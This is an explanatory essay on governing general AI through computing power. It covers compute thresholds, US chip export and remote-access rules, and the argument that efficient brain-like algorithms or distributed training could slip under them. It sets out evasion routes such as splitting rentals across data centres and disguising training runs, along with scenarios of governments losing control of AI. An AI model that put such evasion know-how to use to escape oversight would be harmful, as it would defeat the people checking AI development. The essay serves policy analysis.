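# Governing general AI that could be trained with little computing power

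## How AI is governed through computing power today

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. Developers of the most advanced AI systems rely on very large numbers of specialised chips, which few firms make and which governments can count, license or withhold. Much of today's regulation of advanced AI is based on this fact and on the assumption that nobody can build a highly capable system without a great deal of hardware.

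A minority of researchers doubt that training general AI, meaning AI able to learn and do most human intellectual work, will always take a lot of computing power. If someone found a way to train it on a few chips of a kind that many people can buy, officials could learn almost nothing by monitoring hardware. They would have to rely on other means, such as steering research, keeping secrets, licensing, intelligence work, liability law and stronger defences for the likely targets of attack.

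### Training, running and counting

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. To train it, a developer runs data through the model while a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. This work is usually counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make it, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

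The compute a chip supplies is its speed multiplied by the time it runs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an A100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The later H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak, roughly three times as much, and people often measure a stock of mixed chips in "H100-equivalents". Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far more than one such chip could supply in a week and ten thousand times as much as GPT-2 needed. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

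There is no agreed standard for which operations to count when measuring the computing power used to train a model. Developers first do one large run ("pre-training") and then refine the result in smaller steps ("fine-tuning"). European law counts both. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds about one per cent and different firms may repeat it many times on the same model.

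Running a finished model also takes computing power, called deployment compute or inference compute. Producing a single answer takes far less than training did, but answering millions of users can take more in total. Governments could also monitor the chips used for this, but current controls focus on training.

### Why chips make a good handle

Regulators would prefer to act on what a model can do, but people often discover a model's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). By then somebody may have stolen it or done harm with it. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and the company that supplies the chips can check the figure afterwards without learning what the developer was building.

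The amount of computing power used to train a model loosely tracks its abilities. Researchers have found that a model's errors shrink predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to have wider abilities. Because compute is expensive, a rule that applies only to enormous training runs spares universities and small companies.

Many steps in making advanced AI chips are each done by only one to three companies worldwide, according to Belfield, whereas each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By this measure, AI chips are easier to control than the equipment for a nuclear programme. A government can also refuse chips to a company that breaks the rules, as Belfield recommends, but it cannot withhold a published idea. If spending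 kept growing as he projected, a leading training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and draw five gigawatts of electricity, which would be impossible to hide.

Belfield writes, however, that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms lower the compute a given ability requires, and they expect this to happen gradually. Whether it could happen suddenly is disputed.

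### The rules in December 2026

Three kinds of rule use the handle: compute thresholds, controls on chip exports, and "know-your-customer" duties for those who rent out computing power.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties begin. President Biden set the earliest one in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began to apply in August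 2025. California's governor vetoed a first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, but signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. It has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and chiefly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Crossing a threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous, and Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models officials should examine more closely.

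The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the controls have changed irregularly since then. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an exporter needed a licence to ship such chips to about 40 countries, and also to ship them anywhere in the world for a company headquartered in China or another state under a US arms embargo. On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the agency had never enforced, including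 its control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models.

Congress may go further. In early December, Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill. The bills had not yet become law.

The know-your-customer duties are the newest part. They were added because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence if an exporter knows that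 its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or other embargoed states more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Linked data centres count as a single data centre. Data centres that already sell more than the permitted amount to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

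This may not all survive a legal challenge. The agency used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the power to regulate such rentals. The House passed a version, but the bill has not become law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, and the agency has now acted without it.

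### A training run that the rules would miss

All three controls depend on large numbers of chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that future general AI will not need them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he treats the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. It must be simple enough for a rather small genome to specify, yet the same brain design produced farming, science and rockets without modification. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has found. He thinks large language models (systems like GPT-4, which learn mainly by imitating human text) lack it, but that brain-like AI, built on the brain's learning principles, would have it. He guesses that such an AI with human ability and speed would need something like one consumer gaming chip, even to train from scratch, and 1,000 times less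 training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022.

His benchmark for 2022 is GPT-4. A thousandth of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below California's. An H100 at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 230 days, and ten H100s would need 23. The same division gives the other entries here:

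| Number of H100s, at peak speed | GPT-4's training (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Byrnes's guess (2 × 10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 630 years | about 230 days |
| 10 | about 63 years | about 23 days |
| 750 (the US limit on rented computing power) | about 310 days | about 7 hours |
| 10,000 | about 23 days | about 33 minutes |

Real training runs are slower than peak speed, so all these times are underestimates. That hardly affects the conclusion, because ten chips running at a third of peak would finish Byrnes's run in ten weeks. He expects researchers to use "ten H100s or whatever" and to train a system to adult level in perhaps a couple of weeks.

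Byrnes says he will not defend his guess in that essay, and refers readers to his earlier work on what the brain computes. The brain shows that some algorithm can do what people do, but not how many operations a computer would need for the same job, so the thousandfold saving depends on Byrnes's own reading of neuroscience. His view is also in the minority, since by his own estimate more than 95 per cent of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead to superhuman AI by a continuous path, and he grants that he could be wrong about that. Even if his guess were too low by a factor of a hundred, the training run would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. Ten chips would then need more than six years, but 750 could finish in about a month.

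The European Commission relies on providers to report models that cross its computing threshold, and if Byrnes were right, this one would fall far below it. California's law would not cover it either. Export officials have no authority over a group in the United States that buys ten chips from a domestic seller. A group in China would break American rules if it obtained H100s without a licence, but it would need to smuggle only a boxful, while a conventional project would need thousands. It might also manage with weaker hardware that the export rules don't restrict, since they apply only to the most advanced chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

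Renting would be easier still. A foreign data centre may offer a Chinese company 75 times the computing power of ten H100s before anyone needs a licence, so the operator might not have to apply for one even if it knew who the customer was. A customer that rented up to the limit could finish the whole training run in a working day, while training GPT-4 would keep the same chips busy for most of a year. The limit makes sense for the kind of AI its drafters had in mind. WilmerHale calls it notably low, because the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

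Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to use it. He thinks a government that knew where every giant data centre was, and what code each was running, would be only marginally better off.

### Before discovery, while secret, after spread

General AI that could be trained with little computing power would permanently remove the hardware bottleneck. The prospects for other forms of control would vary by method and over time, depending in large part on who knows the algorithm.

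Before anyone discovers how to train general AI with little computing power, the work that might lead to it looks like ordinary science, with researchers trying out small models and publishing their papers and code. Officials cannot single out the dangerous project because the people running it do not know it is dangerous either. Byrnes thinks regulation of such work is too remote a prospect to be worth discussing.

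*While the algorithm is secret*, only one or a few groups have it. They may work openly for a company or a government, or run a clandestine project hidden from authorities or states that have forbidden or restricted such work. It matters a great deal who these few people are and whether they can keep the secret. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible only at this stage, if a single group or consortium that is far ahead of the rest and very good at secrecy uses its lead for careful testing. He expects the delay to last months at best.

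Once the algorithm has spread publicly, no authority can withdraw it. Authorities can only limit what people do with it and protect whatever they might attack.

The secret stage could be brief. Byrnes considers two years a high estimate for the time it would take a method to go from seeming irrelevant to far outperforming people, and he does not rule out that this could happen in a single training run. Governments also could not be sure which stage they were in, because if a group made the discovery and kept it secret, officials elsewhere would continue regulating as though nobody had made it.

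## How compute controls could stop working

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), compute thresholds work only while advanced models need large clusters of chips that governments can watch, and while models trained below the threshold are harmless. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have drafted an international agreement against building superhuman AI too early.

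Several changes could break one or both conditions. Developers may need less compute each year for the same result. They may split one training run among many small sites, or get better answers from a small model by letting it run for longer. Someone may also find a new kind of algorithm that needs very little compute from the start, as Byrnes expects.

### Cheaper training every year

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute, by changing the model's design or training method and by using better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor, so 3× a year means the compute needed falls to a third each year. Most published estimates are between about 3× and 60× a year. They vary this much partly because they measure different things.

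The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute that later developers need to match existing abilities falls. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the refinement that follows pre-training. For each level on an index of model ability, it fits a line through the models that successively set records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average with levels weighted by the analyst's own judgement falls about 60-fold. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

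Ho later reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The error bars on the estimates he collected run from 1.1× to 300×. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and models soon score too highly on any one test for it to track progress over many years. His best guess for all training compute is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, who has run his own training experiments, reports a much lower figure of about 1.6× a year when the data and the size of the model are held fixed.

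A 500-fold fall in the computing power needed for training would bring a model at the European threshold down to Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI, about three weeks' work for ten H100s. The time required is the logarithm of the total fall divided by the logarithm of the yearly fall, so at 3× a year this would take log 500 ÷ log 3, or about 5.7 years. A model at California's threshold would need a 5,000-fold fall to reach the same level.

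| Yearly rate | What it measures | Time for a 500-fold fall | Time for a 5,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | 13 years | 18 years |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 10× | All training compute, Ho's best guess | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 16× | Catching up, 2023–2025, median | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 60× | Catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

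These times apply to models as capable as those now at the thresholds. General AI might need far more compute at first, in which case it would take longer before ten chips could train it.

It is also unclear whether the rates would hold for so long. Ho notes that at 10× a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 imply a millionfold gain, although the two models' algorithms do not look very different. He thinks better data explains much of it. Developers now filter their data heavily and often train small models on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation requires someone to train the larger model first, so a government that prevented that training run would also prevent any catching up that relies on distilling the model.

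Some of the efficiency gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small experiments they could account for less than a hundredfold. The rest seems to come from a few inventions that help more as runs grow, above all the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

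A small developer would get less benefit from the same invention, but this may do little to protect thresholds. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP in one second, so runs that count as small in these experiments are tiny compared with three weeks of training on ten chips. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain would exceed 20,000×, though Epoch AI warns that this extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

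Byrnes doubts that language models have improved so quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, better learning algorithms have cut the computing needed by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He says he has never trained a language model. His test case is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He roughly divides the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data would reduce the number of FLOP used in training. Together they account for 40×, or about 1.7× a year, which is close to Gundlach's figure.

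The faster rates of progress are still the safer guide for planning. They may overstate progress, because developers can tune new models to the tests, but a group copying an existing ability would use better data and distillation as well as better algorithms. Barnett recommends lowering the regulatory threshold if dangerous models become trainable beneath it. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules, and governments would have to find and monitor smaller clusters. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

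### Splitting the run, or running the model for longer

A developer could hide a large training run by dividing it among many sites. In distributed training, many clusters work on one model and exchange updates over a network, so each site can stay below the size that attracts attention. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups publish methods for this. He cites a 2026 project in which participants who did not need to trust one another trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

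The American limit on rented computing power applies to each data centre separately, so a customer could stay under it by splitting its orders among several. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,500 in total. At peak speed, these could supply GPT-4's training compute in about a month, if the company could make them work together efficiently.

Computing providers might not notice that a customer is training a general AI. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that accuracy falls when a customer spreads the work over several providers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Ansari also finds that the European Union, the United States and the United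 Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

The Transformer newsletter's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that the fear of companies evading these thresholds is misplaced, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive for a large firm with shareholders and staff, but less so for a state-run project, and it weakens as training gets cheaper.

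Distributed training does not reduce the total FLOP required, so it still needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or having intelligence agencies do the search.

Developers can also improve results after training. "Reasoning" models work through a problem for longer before answering, which uses more deployment compute but leaves the training figure unchanged. A small model could stay under a threshold that counts only training compute, yet become dangerous when it runs for long enough. Barnett adds that running a model that long may take so much compute that only large, monitored clusters could do it.

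### What governments could not undo

A fundamentally different approach to AI could make the threshold irrelevant all at once. Barnett considers this more speculative than steady progress, and sees a spectrum between the two. It is one of 15 ways he thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and he rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and gains from longer running; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate without people |
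| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Defeating the monitoring of chips; the influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The entries in the top row concern knowledge and files, which people can copy easily. Barnett explains why deletion is difficult. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different chips. Even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Distributed training also relies on published methods, but governments still have countermeasures against it, which may explain its milder rating.

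The pathways also make one another worse. Algorithmic progress weakens compute controls more if there are many untracked chips, and the failure of research restrictions could lead directly to better algorithms. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could carry out the next round of AI research alone. Governments might learn that they had passed the point only afterwards. He concludes that they should act early, while the measures are cheap.

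His reasoning would support acting early at almost any date, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend now. Several of the measures he recommends, such as tracking chips and keeping chip-making concentrated, also strengthen compute controls. They would help against distributed training and gradual progress, but do little against an algorithm that needs only ten chips.

### How much warning there would be

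Governments could build other defences if the danger became visible early enough. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects almost no warning. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. By that estimate, ten researchers could get there in at most three years. He says *AI 2027*, a forecast about language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

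Byrnes bases this view on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models quickly gain many abilities by imitating human text, but he thinks this limits them to roughly what humans already know. Brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. He expects most of the difficulty to come before such a system can do anything useful. After that, more training and a little more research would make it more capable than people.

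Few people would pay attention to a general AI that needed little compute, or invest in it, while it looked worse than the language models everyone already has. Its developers would not need a product to pay for chips, because it would need so little compute. Byrnes thinks superintelligence might arrive before they had finished testing.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under the essay. He expects weaker and less efficient versions to come first, at "massive computational scale". He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, or train them on large amounts of human text, which would make them useful sooner and spread the change over a longer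 period.

Greenblatt also draws a different lesson from Go, that AI can take a long time to pass through the human range. Go and chess programs took many years to do so, and he estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player. A simple core idea does not guarantee fast progress either. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet they took years of research.

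In a partial reply, Byrnes argued that imitation would hinder brain-like AI. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate learns to repeat it. He thinks that combining imitation with brain-like AI would produce something no better than a language model, so nobody would notice it. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's AlphaGo. Greenblatt answered that this comparison supports his own view, because it implies that language models would automate much human work before the new approach overtook them, and that overtaking them would take a year or two and vast computing resources.

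The disagreement depends on whether an inefficient early version would already do something that language models can't. If so, developers would have a reason to run it on a huge cluster as soon as it worked. Past experience gives Greenblatt's view some support. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. But those advances came from the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to be replaced. He sees the history of language models as weak evidence for his own view, because he thinks researchers soon came close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allowed.

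Current thresholds would probably catch the early version Greenblatt imagines, which needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime. A comment in the same discussion puts a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the early version would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both the European and the Californian thresholds. If Byrnes's much lower guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP is closer, the early version would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above only the European one.

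On Greenblatt's view, a government that kept its reporting rules could have a year or more to prepare. That is long enough to extend powers it already has, since the American rule on rented computing gave data centres 90 days to comply, but too short for measures that depend on new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The government might also have less time than Greenblatt suggests, because a system that automates AI research could bring the efficient version sooner.

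On Byrnes's view, governments would have to build every lever before the new approach is discovered, when they could not point to a working system to justify the cost. He guesses that the approach is 5 to 25 years away, so there may be plenty of time, but the last two years before discovery would look much like the earlier ones. Governments cannot tell in advance which of the two views is right, so they should start with the levers that take longest to build, whichever view they find more likely.

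### The argument over keeping thresholds

Much like Heim and Koessler, Transformer defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and governments would restrict only the models that failed. So far, the most capable language models have been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in such models first. Without a threshold, a government that wanted the same assurance would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which could ruin small companies. Other measures, such as the number of users, are often available only after release.

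Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made the opposite case in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). He argued that companies generally want to grow, so a banking law that applies above a certain size in some sense works with their ambitions. Compute is a cost, which companies want to cut even without a rule. He cites an openly available model from the AI company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. This compares the models' sizes, though, and doesn't directly measure their training compute.

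Ball thinks regulators then face two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, which he believes already test their models seriously, while smaller ones soon build equally capable models without regulators watching. If they leave it where it is, cheaper chips will eventually subject much of the industry to rules meant for a few companies. He would instead adapt existing law and have government agencies develop voluntary safety standards and testing guidance.

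Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that training compute is a poor guide to ability, since the 180-billion-parameter model Falcon performs worse than an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Cohere sells models and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the comparison shows that a large training run can produce a weak model. A compute threshold would fail as a first filter if a small run could produce the most capable model, which the comparison does not show.

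The two sides agree more than they seem to. Ball would still let governments require reports from developers at the largest scale, and Transformer would not make compute the only test for whether a company may release a model. Neither was writing about general AI that needs only a few chips, and Transformer explicitly does not address what to do once smaller models have dangerous abilities.

The reporting duty is worth keeping for that problem because it is a small burden and would warn governments if Greenblatt is right. The scenario Byrnes describes would never trigger it. Transformer mentions a wider rule that would also cover any model as capable as those above the threshold. That rule would apply to a system trained on ten chips, but officials could enforce it only if they knew the system existed.

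## Slowing or steering research before an efficient algorithm is found

Until someone finds an efficient algorithm for general AI, governments have no dangerous model to seize or secret to guard. They can only influence which research people do, and in what order. Funders can choose which research to fund, and scientists can agree not to run certain experiments. Both groups can also try to speed up protective discoveries so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. These methods don't depend on chips being scarce or on new laws, but someone has to judge where a line of research leads before the results are in.

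### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002, as Nielsen (2024) recounts. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turn the idea into a principle for governments, philanthropic funders and companies. Their example is energy, where low-emission technologies have received preferential support as substitutes for polluting ones. To do the same elsewhere, a funder must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

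Changing the timing of research is less demanding for a government than banning it. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that prohibiting technology went against "the whole ethos of the industrial age", partly because inventions are hard to separate from the underlying science. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses his objection and suggests that, if AI may soon transform the world, changing the order of scientific advances for even several years could be quite valuable.

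Slowing science as a whole is harder to justify. The same work reviews economic models in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period even though it makes each year riskier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI by some years could reduce the total risk, but delaying it by centuries would increase it. Each extra year of research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, probably helps less than the year before, and during the delay somebody might invent another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

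### The brain's drives before its learning algorithm

Byrnes has proposed an order for neuroscience research. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out more or less random and learns during a lifetime. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows logic that the genes specify. It produces innate drives and reactions, including those from which compassion, spite and the sense of justice develop.

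Developers of brain-like AI would need a substitute for the Steering Subsystem. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, that substitute is the reward function, which scores what the system does and so shapes the goals it learns. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes imagines these developers finding a slot labelled "reward function" in their code and not knowing what to put there. Early on, they could try one reward function, switch the AI off when it misbehaved, and try another. He expects this approach to fail catastrophically once the AI is capable enough.

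He therefore wants scientists to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first, above all the circuits behind human social instincts, and the cortex second, ideally after a very long gap. If they do it the other way round, people will be experimenting with an algorithm capable of general AI before anyone knows how to make it care about humans. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he complains that neuroscience is heading that way. He estimates that almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He also thinks the cortex is the easier problem because its structure is so uniform.

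Byrnes therefore favours connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. A wiring map of an adult cortex mostly records what the animal has learned, much as a file of parameters records the result of training but reveals little about the training method. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate circuits that each do a particular job, and evolution fixed much of their wiring. Better maps would therefore speed up the half of neuroscience that he wants first and hardly affect the other half.

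Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses an example to explain the hardest part of Byrnes's theory. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels shame, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. He suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict how the Steering Subsystem is about to react, which ties learned ideas, such as "respected scientist", to innate responses.

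Some evidence fits his division of the brain. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect to find the brain's detailed evolved instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. These findings do not test his account of shame or compassion. According to Asterisk, the theory is far from validated in its details, and testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

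The maps may also come too late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for a complete primate map in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of an adult fruit fly's brain replied that a mouse map within a decade would be somewhat optimistic, and that a primate map might take a few decades. People still have to proofread the maps, and imaging methods do not yet scale to large brains. Byrnes expects brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, so on the engineer's schedule a human map could arrive after the algorithm. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem, the regions Byrnes most wants to see, would be a smaller job.

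A funder who accepted Byrnes's order of research would have to pay for the design of reward functions as well as for wiring maps, because maps alone would not be enough. A 2026 revision of his introductory course, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, makes such design a research priority. Byrnes writes that by the start of 2025 he sensed diminishing returns from puzzling over neuroscience and turned to applying what he knew, which he found much harder. He has considered giving an AI particular desires directly, or copying something like human social instincts into its reward function, and he sees "severe issues" with both. His biggest worry about the instincts is that they may produce decent behaviour only in beings that run at human speed and live in a society where no one is overwhelmingly powerful. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026,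 still describes them as a possible starting point.

### The case for learning safety from the brain

Many neuroscientists are less concerned about the order of research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, and cooperate. If scientists knew which features of the brain make this possible, they could build them into AI. The paper reviews proposals such as simulating an animal's brain and body, fine-tuning AI on recordings of brain activity, and inferring the brain's reward functions.

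They acknowledge that the humans they take as a model fight wars and show systematic biases, so they recommend copying selected properties rather than whole minds. They prefer methods that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, and they warn that some ways of replicating neural systems could raise the risk.

That preference amounts to differential technology development, and it is partly compatible with Byrnes's view. Inferring the brain's reward functions is close to what he wants done first. Models of how the visual system responds mostly capture what an animal has already learned, so by his reasoning about wiring maps, they should reveal little about the learning algorithm. He would have most reason to fear the proposal to build better general architectures for thinking. But Mineault and colleagues judge each proposal separately, while Byrnes is concerned with the order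 of discoveries. A project could pass their test and still help someone work out early how the cortex learns.

Others want the same research to improve both safety and capability. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends adding actions, a hierarchical structure and episodic memory to today's large models, in the hope of making them safer, easier to interpret and more efficient. If this works, the safer system will also be more powerful, so a funder cannot support the safety gains without also supporting the capability gains.

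### Who is paying for efficient learning

The public bodies that would have to steer this research already fund work on efficient learning. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on "NeuroAI", meaning AI that draws on neuroscience. In their workshop report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out that large language models learn in a long and expensive first phase and then stop updating their parameters, while people keep learning all their lives. They want AI that also keeps learning, and that needs less data and energy. A later report on the workshop, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), sets out a research plan and lists "unsustainable energy and data inefficiency" as one of three gaps in current AI.

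Military and intelligence agencies have an interest too. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a manifesto for the field, lists grants from the defence research agency DARPA, its intelligence counterpart IARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the National Institutes of Health and several private foundations. Byrnes's safety work depends on one philanthropic funder, the Astera Institute.

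Private investors have since put in far more money:

| Company | Announced | Sum | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | December 2025 | $475 million | Computers that approach the brain's energy efficiency |
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180 million | Models that learn from much less data |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | "World models" that predict how a situation will unfold |
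| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | Systems that learn from their own experience and not from human text |

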